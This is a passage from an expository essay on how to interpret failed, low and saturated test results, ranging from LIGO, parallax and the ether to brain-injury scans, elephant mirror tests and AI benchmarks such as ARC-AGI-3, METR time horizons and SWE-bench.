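Injections also exposed weaknesses in the search. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an earlier blind injection that fell during a period of ground vibration. A routine filter had thrown out the data from that period, so the signal was missing from the final list of candidates. In *GW070605* (2026), Fong, Cannon and colleagues reanalysed LIGO's early data and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007, but it turned out to be an undocumented test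 signal. The original search could not have found this signal because it examined only periods when at least two detectors were running, and only one was running at the time.

Moving a mirror is still a substitute for a wave. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* that their equipment pushes on the mirrors, unlike a real wave, and that the detector responds slightly differently as a result. They add that physicists understand the difference well and it matters only at high frequencies. A follower of Collins could still object, but would now have to explain why a small, well-understood difference would make the detector miss a real wave.

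### Tycho Brahe and the missing parallax

If the Earth travels round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year against more distant ones, an effect called parallax. In the late sixteenth century the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who worked without a telescope, measured the positions of stars to within about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. He saw no parallax and took this as evidence that the Earth stands still.

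In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni at about 0.3 arcseconds. Parallax is by convention half of a star's full swing from side to side, so the full swing was about 0.6 arcseconds. Tycho's instruments were accurate to about one arcminute (60 arcseconds), which was too coarse by a factor of about 100. For the nearest star beyond the Sun the factor would have been about 40, so he could not have detected the effect in any star.

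Tycho was therefore almost certain to see no parallax whether or not the Earth moved, which makes the likelihood ratio of his observation about 1. But he couldn't have known this, because it depended on the distances to the stars. His measurements did rule out a moving Earth with stars closer than about 7,000 times the distance to the Sun. He knew that more distant stars would explain the result, but he thought such distances absurd. A star of middling brightness looked about an arcminute wide to him, and at that distance it would have to be as wide as the Earth's orbit. The apparent width was an optical illusion, so his mistake was to assume that stars were as wide as they looked, which is an auxiliary assumption in Duhem's sense.

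Astronomers learned that the Earth moves before anyone had measured a parallax. In the 1720s James Bradley was looking for parallax and found a different yearly shift, of about 20 arcseconds either way, caused by the Earth's motion combined with the finite speed of light. This shift was independent evidence that the Earth moves, and it showed that his telescope could detect small yearly shifts. He judged that he would have noticed a parallax of one arcsecond. His failure to see one was now evidence that the stars were very far away.

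### The search for the ether

Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether, just as sound is a wave in air. If the Earth moves through the ether at 30 kilometres per second, its speed round the Sun, light should take slightly longer to go out and back along the direction of motion than across it. Albert Michelson built an instrument that splits a beam of light, sends the halves along two arms at right angles, and recombines them to make a pattern of bright and dark fringes. Turning the instrument through a right angle swaps the roles of the arms, which should move the pattern by

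shift in fringes = (2*L* ÷ λ) × (*v*² ÷ *c*²)

where *L* is the length of each arm, λ the wavelength of the light, *v* the speed through the ether and *c* the speed of light.

In 1887 Michelson and Edward Morley bounced the light back and forth between mirrors to get an effective arm length of 11 metres, about 20 million wavelengths. The Earth moves at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so *v*² ÷ *c*² is one in 100 million. The expected shift was therefore 2 × 20 million ÷ 100 million, or 0.4 of a fringe. They observed less than 0.02, and probably less than 0.01, which is one fortieth of the expected shift. Since the shift is proportional to the square of the speed, any speed through the ether was probably less than about a sixth of the Earth's orbital speed.

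Michelson and Morley could have detected a shift 20 times smaller than the one they expected, whereas Tycho could only have detected one 100 times larger than the real shift. Michelson's instrument also responded to disturbances. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, quotes Ian Hacking's remark that horses passing outside upset Michelson's measurements until he floated the apparatus on mercury. In Michelson's first attempt, in 1881, the arms were about a tenth as long, so the expected shift was only 0.04 of a fringe. That was barely more than the measurement error, so he learned little from finding no shift.

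The ether could still be defended after the 1887 result. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz each suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion, by just enough to cancel the expected effect. This meant giving up the assumption that the arms keep their length. Cronbach and Meehl say that anyone who changes a theory to fit a failed prediction needs fresh evidence for the change. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike used arms of different lengths, so that shrinking alone would not hide the effect of the Earth's changing speed. They again saw no shift. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, explained the 1887 result without an ether and correctly predicted the 1932 one.

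### How to check a test that has failed

The first thing to look for is a positive control. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo was searching for particles with a third or two thirds of an electron's charge. At first his apparatus measured charges of every size. Experiments since the early twentieth century had shown that charge comes in whole units, so the apparatus was faulty. After he moved its plates further apart, it measured whole units, and his failure to find fractions became worth reporting. Similarly, doctors who scan unresponsive patients for signs of awareness can try the scan on healthy volunteers, and AI evaluators can train a skill into a model and see whether their test finds it.

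A positive control shows that a test can detect something, but testers also need to know how weak a signal it can detect, and at what threshold. Fong and colleagues compared old and new methods of searching LIGO's data. The two were about equally sensitive at the threshold where a signal is only just lost in the noise. But if analysts accepted only signals that noise would imitate once in 7,000 years, the new method would find about 55 times as many as the old one. Similarly, showing that a test detects expert programmers does not show that it detects competent beginners.

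Independent methods can catch errors that a single method would repeat. Biologists see the same pattern of dense spots in cells through several kinds of microscope, and instruments that work so differently are very unlikely to all produce the same illusion. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske applied this idea to psychological tests with a procedure that measures several traits, each by several methods, and compares all the scores. For example, researchers could test AI models on chemistry and programming, using both multiple-choice questions and practical tasks. If the multiple-choice scores for the two subjects correlate more strongly with each other than each does with the practical scores in its own subject, the questions are probably measuring skill at multiple choice.

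Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they all find nothing. If several methods show the same spots, the match needs explaining, but a hundred astronomers with instruments like Tycho's would all have missed stellar parallax because the instruments weren't precise enough to detect it. Weber's critics, who failed to find the gravitational waves he reported, were convincing because they had calibrated their detectors as well as outnumbering him.

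Finally, someone who blames the test should predict where it will fail and where it will work, because otherwise they could explain away any failure. An optician who suspects that a patient can see but can't read should expect the patient to fail on letters of every size but recognise pictures. If the patient recognises large pictures and misses small ones, poor eyesight is probably the problem.

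### Telling a capability from a proxy

In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) wants AI researchers to make these predictions before they build a benchmark. They would first define the capability precisely, then work out what a system must have inside it to possess that capability, and then ask whether the benchmark could distinguish the capability from a proxy, a simpler behaviour that earns the same score. A benchmark fails this check if a system without the required mechanism can pass it, or if it cannot single out a system that has the mechanism.

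Kalaitzidis applies the check to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously. The three researchers would compare how many attempts a machine and a human need to learn a new task, and measure how many hours of exposure a machine needs to learn language as well as a child does. Kalaitzidis objects that a machine might match the human figures without learning from its surroundings in the way the proposal describes. One remedy is to cut off the feedback a machine gets from its surroundings while it learns. A machine that depends on this feedback should then do worse, while one that relies on earlier training should not.

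This is a useful test of how a machine learns. It is more doubtful as a test of what the machine can do, because a machine that learned everything as quickly as a person would be a capable learner whatever mechanism it used. The check also needs a theory of the mechanism, and we don't have one for many capabilities. Kalaitzidis describes its results as candidate criteria that researchers would still have to try out.

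### When there is no positive control

For some capabilities, as for many disputed psychological constructs, there is no subject that everyone agrees has the property, so testers cannot measure a test's sensitivity directly. Suppose a test has a specificity of 95%, and its sensitivity could be anything from 5% to 95%. Someone who was 50% sure that a subject had the capability could be right to stay at 50% after a fail, or to drop to 5%, depending on the sensitivity. Repeating the test does not narrow this range, since whatever made it miss the capability once may make it miss every time.

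Human beings are the obvious positive control for a test of general intelligence. But a test that detects it in people may miss it in a machine that works differently, or indicate it in one that lacks it, so Collins's worry about substitutes applies here too. Testers can reduce this worry, but not remove it, by using several substitutes that differ from the target in different ways.

Specificity is easier to measure because it requires only cases where the property is known to be absent. Abadie and colleagues shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that no real wave could line up in both, then counted the remaining coincidences. AI evaluators can similarly use older systems that lack the capability. If these systems almost never pass a test, passing it can provide strong evidence that a capability is present, even if nobody knows how often the test misses one. Until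 someone measures that miss rate, failing the test cannot show that the capability is absent.

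## Low scores from subjects who have the capability

Researchers have found that some tests have very high miss rates. For example, brain scans used to detect awareness in injured patients missed most of those who could visibly follow instructions. Cognitive scientists have long had an explanation for how someone can have an ability and still do badly when tested on it.

### Competence and performance

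In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who gets lost in a long English sentence still knows the grammar but has run out of memory or attention, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

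Competence in this sense is a kind of knowledge, but it is close to a capability. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, for example, defines competence roughly as what one can do "under amenable conditions". People can disagree about which conditions count as amenable. Chomsky treated a short memory as a limit on performance rather than competence, but someone hiring a simultaneous interpreter would count a good memory as part of the competence.

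Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes how psychologists used the distinction between performance and competence to revise their view of babies. Babies drop their toys as if they don't know that things fall. But when researchers staged puppet shows in which an object hung in the air with nothing under it, babies stared at it longer than at an object resting on a surface, as if it surprised them. They seem to have expected unsupported objects to fall all along, and the dropped toys mostly reflected how well they could control their hands.

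### From a capability to a score

A girl who can add may still get a low score on a written arithmetic test, because she also has to understand the questions, see the page, want to do well, remember numbers while she works, and write down the answers. A problem with any one of these is enough to lower her score. The instructions may be in a language she is still learning, or she may have left her glasses at home. She may be bored, forget what she carried in a long sum, or have her wrist in plaster.

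Small chances of failure at each step add up. If each of the five steps goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five go right 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, so the test would miss 41% of the children who can add.

Language models face similar obstacles. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that the extra demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. Firestone suggests three ways to remove such obstacles when comparing people with machines, and gives an experiment for each.

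One way to compare machines and people more fairly is to give the machine a human limitation. Researchers can alter a photograph of a cat so that an image-recognition program calls it a dog, though people notice no change. The program works directly from the digital file, while people look at a screen with imperfect eyes, so its mistake may not show that it sees nothing like people do, as many concluded. When one team looked for alterations that would fool programs even through a simulated human retina, the altered cats began to look like dogs to people too.

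The second is to test people under a machine's limitation. Some programs confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list that doesn't include "black and white bars". Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from the same labels, and the participants' choices agreed with the programs' more often than chance would predict.

The third is to use different test materials for people and programs. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks below a certain size. Programs seemed to get worse only gradually, but the experimenters had chosen pieces that suited people. With pieces chosen to suit the program, its accuracy dropped as sharply as people's did.

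In all three experiments, the test conditions caused at least part of the apparent difference in ability. None of them shows that people and programs see in the same way, and the third found a real difference, since the two needed different pieces of the photograph.

### Patients who cannot move

Some people with severe brain injuries don't respond when a doctor asks them to move a hand or look at an object. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) tested whether such patients could follow an instruction in their heads. Six centres in several countries contributed data on 353 adults. Staff examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale and, within a week, gave commands such as "imagine playing tennis" while recording brain activity. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in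 the brain, electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through the scalp, or both.

At the bedside, 241 of the patients showed no response to commands. Of these, 60 (25%) responded on at least one of the two brain tests. These 60 included 28 of the 140 patients classed as unconscious from the bedside examination.

The other 112 patients did follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, so they can serve as a positive control. The brain tests detected a response in only 43 of them. If we treat all 112 as able to do what the tests required, the tests missed 69 capable patients and had a sensitivity of 38%.

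A negative result from such a test is only weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. A patient who can follow commands gets a negative result 62% of the time. If the tests never give a false positive, a patient who can't will always get one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.62. A doctor who was 50% sure that a patient could follow commands should still be 38% sure after a negative result. If 5% of patients who can't follow commands test positive by mistake, the figure is 39%.

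The low sensitivity also suggests that more than 25% of the unresponsive patients could follow commands. If the tests detect 38% of those who can and give no false positives, the true share would be about 65%. Slightly more than half of the 181 unresponsive patients with negative results would then be able to follow commands.

Bodien and colleagues do not give these figures, which depend heavily on the choice of positive control. When the centres tried their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers, they detected responses in 70% to 100% of them. A sensitivity of 70% would mean that 36% of unresponsive patients could follow commands, as could 14% of those with negative results. The visibly responsive patients are probably the better control because they too have injured brains. But unresponsive patients may have worse injuries, which would make the tests less sensitive for them, or may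 have lost mainly the ability to move, which would make the tests more sensitive.

Bodien and colleagues explain why the tests miss so many people. A patient has to concentrate on the imagined task for minutes at a time, which probably takes more memory and attention than squeezing a hand once. Patients' alertness also varies from hour to hour. The researchers set strict statistical thresholds to be sure that positive results were real, and accepted a high miss rate as a result. This is sensible if doctors use only the positive results.

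Testing with both fMRI and EEG seems to miss fewer capable patients. Among the visibly responsive patients, 58% of those who had both tests responded on at least one, compared with 31% of those who had only fMRI and 22% of those who had only EEG. With a sensitivity of 58%, a negative result on both would lower a 50% probability that a patient has the capability to 30%. However, patients were not randomly assigned to one or both tests, and the centres differed widely in their methods and patients. The share of unresponsive patients who tested positive ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another.

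Doctors learned from fMRI or EEG that the 60 patients could follow commands. The patients' failure to respond at the bedside was not evidence of this ability, and if anything was slight evidence against it, since unresponsive patients tested positive less often than responsive ones (25% against 38%).

### Elephants and mirrors

To test whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror, researchers mark its head where it can see the mark only in the mirror. If the animal uses the mirror to find and touch the mark, they conclude that it recognises itself. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants had shown no sign of recognising themselves. According to *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, a 2023 review, the same elephants could use a mirror to find food. Their failure is therefore more informative than it would be if they could not see or use reflections.

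But the mirror was fairly small and well out of reach of their trunks. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, suspected that elephants need to explore a mirror physically before they can learn what it shows. They installed a mirror 244 centimetres square in a yard at the Bronx Zoo and let three adult females, Happy, Maxine and Patty, go right up to it. Maxine and Patty tried to climb the wall to look behind it. All three behaved in front of the mirror in ways they did not elsewhere, and Maxine used her trunk to pull her ear slowly towards it.

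The researchers then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross on the other. The two paints had nearly the same ingredients, in case the elephants could feel or smell the mark. On the first day, while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of a visit, Happy touched her head on or near the white cross 12 times and never near the invisible one. Maxine and Patty touched neither cross.

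Happy never passed again. She stayed away from the mirror on the second day of marking, and on the third she stood in front of it but ignored the mark. Two months later all three elephants ignored their marks. Plotnik and colleagues point out that apes who recognise themselves also lose interest in a mark within minutes, and that fewer than half of chimpanzees pass in some studies. Elephants may care even less about a spot of paint, since they regularly cover themselves with mud and dust.

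One pass in three is consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so the test's sensitivity is almost unknown. Still, a pass rate of one in three can illustrate how weak the 1989 result was. If every elephant could recognise itself but only one in three passed on any given test, two elephants would both fail 44% of the time. Someone who was 50% sure that elephants have the ability should then still be 31% sure after the two failures, even if the mirror had been large and within reach.

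The two studies also don't show that mirror size caused the different results, because they used different elephants and the mirrors differed in distance as well as size. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same kind of elephant with small and large mirrors, both near and far.

Scientists still disagree about how strong the evidence from Happy's pass is. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* calls the evidence for Asian elephants very uncertain because it comes from a single animal. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales*, nevertheless include Asian elephants among the species with evidence of self-recognition. The failure of two elephants left the question open, and a better test provided some evidence, though not much, that elephants have the ability.

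A test can also avoid mirrors, which suit animals that are interested in how they look. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, had elephants stand on a mat and pick up a stick tied to it. The elephants had to step off the mat before they could hand the stick to the experimenter, and they did so significantly more often than in control trials where stepping off was unnecessary. This suggests that they understood that their own weight was the problem, but an animal could know this about its body without recognising its face, so the result can't replace a pass on the mirror test.

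### A model without its earlier thoughts

AI models take many tests through a harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees and remembers. Harnesses greatly affect scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, where players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people needed.

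In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, although the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the low score to memory. These models reason privately before they act. The benchmark's harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part of the record.

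Bigio and Sanders changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of discarding it, as the original harness did. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. If so, the two settings account for about 25 points of the 35-point gap between the model's original score and the average tester's.

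OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found an even larger effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for a newer model with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

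Those two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. Here are the results for the same setting in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the standard harness, the score fell steeply as the model reasoned less, but with the other harness it hardly changed. One plausible explanation is that a model needs a lot of reasoning at every move if it has to analyze the game from scratch, but less if it can reuse its earlier conclusions.

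A standard harness still has good reasons behind it. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize kept its harness generic to make comparisons between models fairer and their shortcomings easier to see. A harness that a developer has tuned to its own model might do part of the task for the model. Deciding what to write down is also a skill, and a person who couldn't take useful notes on a new game would have a real weakness.

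The human players who set the baseline could remember their thoughts from earlier moves, so the standard harness placed a limit on the model that they did not have. Firestone warns about this kind of mismatch. Carro and colleagues say an evaluator's description of what was evaluated has to include the system's settings, tools and computing budget. On that view, 62.7% and 99.9% are scores for two different systems that contain the same model.

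The standard score fairly measures how well Astra plays when its own notes are its only memory. But the second score showed that the first would have been a poor reason to conclude that Astra could not master unfamiliar games. The better harness did not make the test trivial. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help and scored only 38.3%, though on a different set of games from Astra's.

### Old models and missing settings

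Readers can account for a harness's effect on scores only if the researchers describe the harness. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, posted May 2026, revised September 2026) audited how academic studies report tests of large language models. From 112,303 candidate records, it identified 18,574 papers that tested them in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. A language model did most of the reading, usually from titles and abstracts, and the full text was available for 4,766 papers.

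The median gap between the tested models and the best one available to the public at the time of the test was 10.45 points on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150 points. That gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later.

The size of that gap is uncertain because 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the test, and the auditors estimated the date for the rest. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have exaggerated the gap, or researchers who report dates may also tend to use better models.

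Missing information about settings is a more direct problem for anyone reading a low score. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on models that can reason before answering disclosed whether reasoning was on, so readers usually can't check. Some of the other papers may have had it on, so we can't tell from the audit how many studies got less out of a model than it could do.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, without reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who read only the abstract could reasonably believe that conclusion.

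Handicaps like these can compound, as the steps of the arithmetic test do. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine choices about the model and its settings preserves 90% of what the best system can do, 39% remains. They acknowledge that real settings interact, so the figure is an illustration, not an estimate. They also did not repeat any of the tests, and they warn that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A newer model with better settings might have failed as well.

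### When a low score does count

A low score becomes stronger evidence that a subject lacks the capability as testers remove other causes of failure. In the arithmetic example, 41% of children who can add fail the test. If children who can't add always fail, a 50% probability that a child can add falls to 29% after the child fails. If the teacher makes four of the five steps certain to go right, only 10% of children who can add fail, and a failure lowers the same 50% probability to 9%.

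Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught American Sign Language in the 1970s. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Nim lived with a human family and could sign instead of speaking, but he still learned far fewer words than children with similar experience and never acquired the grammar. Because signing ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, his failure was better evidence than a failure to speak that chimpanzees cannot learn a human language.

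Firestone draws a similar conclusion about a type of image-recognition network that could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. In one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network still did no better than chance after a million. The images were simple, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings can do something similar. The result supports a conclusion about those networks, but not about AI in general.

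An alternative explanation for a low score can at most cancel the evidence against the capability, as with a test that may be broken. If elephants don't care about paint, an elephant that recognises itself might ignore the mark. But an elephant that doesn't recognise itself would ignore it at least as often. Boredom, a distant mirror or a harness that loses information also weakens the evidence against the capability, but doesn't make a low score evidence for it.

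## Scores at the top of the scale

A test can also fail because its takers have become too good for it. When every pupil in a class gets full marks on an arithmetic test, the test is saturated, but the teacher knows they can probably all add. Saturation is the clearest case of a test failing in a way that is more likely if the capability is present.

### How a test runs out of room

Item response theory, which psychologists use to design and score tests, shows how saturation happens. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question (or "item") a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. The chance that the taker gets the question right is

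P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. That chance rises towards 100% as ability increases and falls towards zero as it decreases. The number *a* sets how steeply the chance rises, so a question with a high *a* distinguishes well between people of slightly different ability.

A question reveals most about a taker when its outcome is hard to predict. The theory calls this the question's information and calculates it, writing P for the chance of a right answer, as

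information = *a*²P(1 − P)

The information a question gives about a taker's ability is largest when the taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and close to zero when the taker is almost certain to be right or wrong. Testers add up the information from all the questions, and the standard error of their ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that total.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, all with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Here is how takers of different ability would do:

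| Ability (θ) | Chance of getting each question right | Average score | Chance of full marks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | practically zero | 0.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 88 | 0.000003 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 98.2 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.8 | 0.78 | 2.0 |

Test takers with abilities of 0 and 2 score 38 marks apart on average, but those with abilities of 4 and 6 score less than two marks apart, a difference that luck can easily hide. The testers would need about 10,000 questions of the same kind to measure someone at 6 as precisely as the test measures someone at 0, but only 100 questions with a difficulty of 6.

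### What full marks show

Full marks are about 50,000 times as likely from a taker with an ability of 4 as from one with an ability of 2, so they are overwhelming evidence for 4 over 2. But they are only about five times as likely at 6 as at 4, and 1.2 times as likely at 8 as at 6. Above 8, they are almost equally likely at every ability. A taker with an ability below about 3.5 would get full marks less than 5% of the time, so testers can be fairly confident that the ability is at least that high. They cannot set an upper limit from the score, because a taker with a much higher ability would probably have got full marks too.

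A saturated test is just one whose takers scored near the top, so someone who already knows the scores should not count the saturation as further evidence. This matters for Pesce's argument that AGI exists, which uses saturated benchmarks as a premise.

The lower bound also applies only to the ability that the questions all test. A pocket calculator would get full marks in arithmetic, which shows that it can do arithmetic but not whether it can do algebra. A teacher can reasonably guess that a child with full marks in arithmetic will learn algebra easily, because the two abilities tend to go together in children. To make the same guess about a machine, we would need evidence that they go together in machines.

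### METR's longest tasks

Evaluators of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, are running out of difficult questions. METR, a nonprofit that tests such agents, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve, like the one in item response theory, that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. Human time is a measure of difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

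To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it can do. Without failures, the fitted curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest task. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the new model was clearly better than earlier ones, but it was hard to say how much better.

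METR had recently enlarged its set of tasks, but in its February progress report it described even the larger set as "now nearly saturated" (METR 2026). In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to pass that mark, the technology news site The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR added that the tasks could still be used to identify a much more capable model.

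The human times are uncertain too. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in these times might shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to reanalyse results from 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

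Evaluators can respond to saturation by writing harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of the open-ended tasks was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

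The earlier tasks were mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer could mark. Near-perfect scores were good evidence of skill at such problems, but the November results show why nobody should have read those scores as evidence of good research judgment.

### Flawed and leaked questions

Even the lower bound depends on the questions being sound and new to the test taker. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python software, had problems with both. A model receives the code and a description of the bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from an older benchmark, after engineers screened out faulty problems.

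*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

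The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

Such flaws hold scores down and make a test saturate early. If nobody could honestly pass any of the 82 flawed problems, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models already scored close to that. The true maximum may have been lower, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

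But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Problems like this are useful for detecting contamination, because even a model that is good at programming usually can't pass them unless it has seen the answer.

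OpenAI then had GPT-5 try to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details of the problems. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when told only its identification number. This is convincing evidence that the models had learned some of the answers, but it does not show how much this raised their scores, since a model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out.

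OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If 30% are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient marking explains some of these passes. In 4% to 9% of all the tasks, depending on who did the review, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. In other cases, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

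### Training for the test

A model can also get a misleadingly high score without having seen any of the questions. Goodhart's law is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school that drills its pupils on past exam papers will probably raise their marks more than their understanding.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, suspects that something like this happened to its first two sets of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The official scores come from private puzzles that developers cannot see, but these resemble the public ones. A developer could therefore ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, little in the private ones would be new to the model. The foundation believes leading models have had this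 kind of training, whether or not their developers intended it.

The evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The ARC puzzles are coloured grids, which the model receives as grids of numbers. While reasoning about one puzzle, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt did not include the colour code or name the benchmark.

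Gemini 3 is very unlikely to have guessed the code, so it had almost certainly learned from ARC material. However, it could have picked up the code without any special training, because the public puzzles and discussions of them are on the web. The evidence that Gemini 3 was familiar with ARC is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this familiarity explains its score.

Practice can also produce a real capability. A pupil who works through a thousand past papers may end up good at algebra, and the resulting marks would reflect that ability. Whether practice spoils a test depends on what the testers want to measure. The ARC puzzles are supposed to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen, so practising on a million puzzles seriously undermines the test, even if the system solves every new one correctly.

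### When unanimous results lower confidence

If a test may be giving false positives, a long run of successes can be less convincing than a short one. Lachlan Gunn and colleagues demonstrated this in *Too good to be true* (2016), using the example of a police line-up. Suppose a witness has a 52% chance of picking out the suspect if the suspect is guilty and a 13.3% chance if the suspect is innocent. Suppose also that 1% of line-ups are so biased that every witness picks the suspect, guilty or not, perhaps because nobody else in the row has a beard. The chance that all of *n* witnesses pick the suspect is then

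P(all pick the suspect | guilty) = 0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.01

P(all pick the suspect | innocent) = 0.99 × 0.133ⁿ + 0.01

If the police start out 50% sure that the suspect is guilty, their confidence should change as follows:

| Witnesses who all pick the suspect | Probability of guilt if 1% of line-ups are biased | Probability of guilt if no line-up is biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 80% |
| 2 | 91% | 94% |
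| 3 | 92% | 98% |
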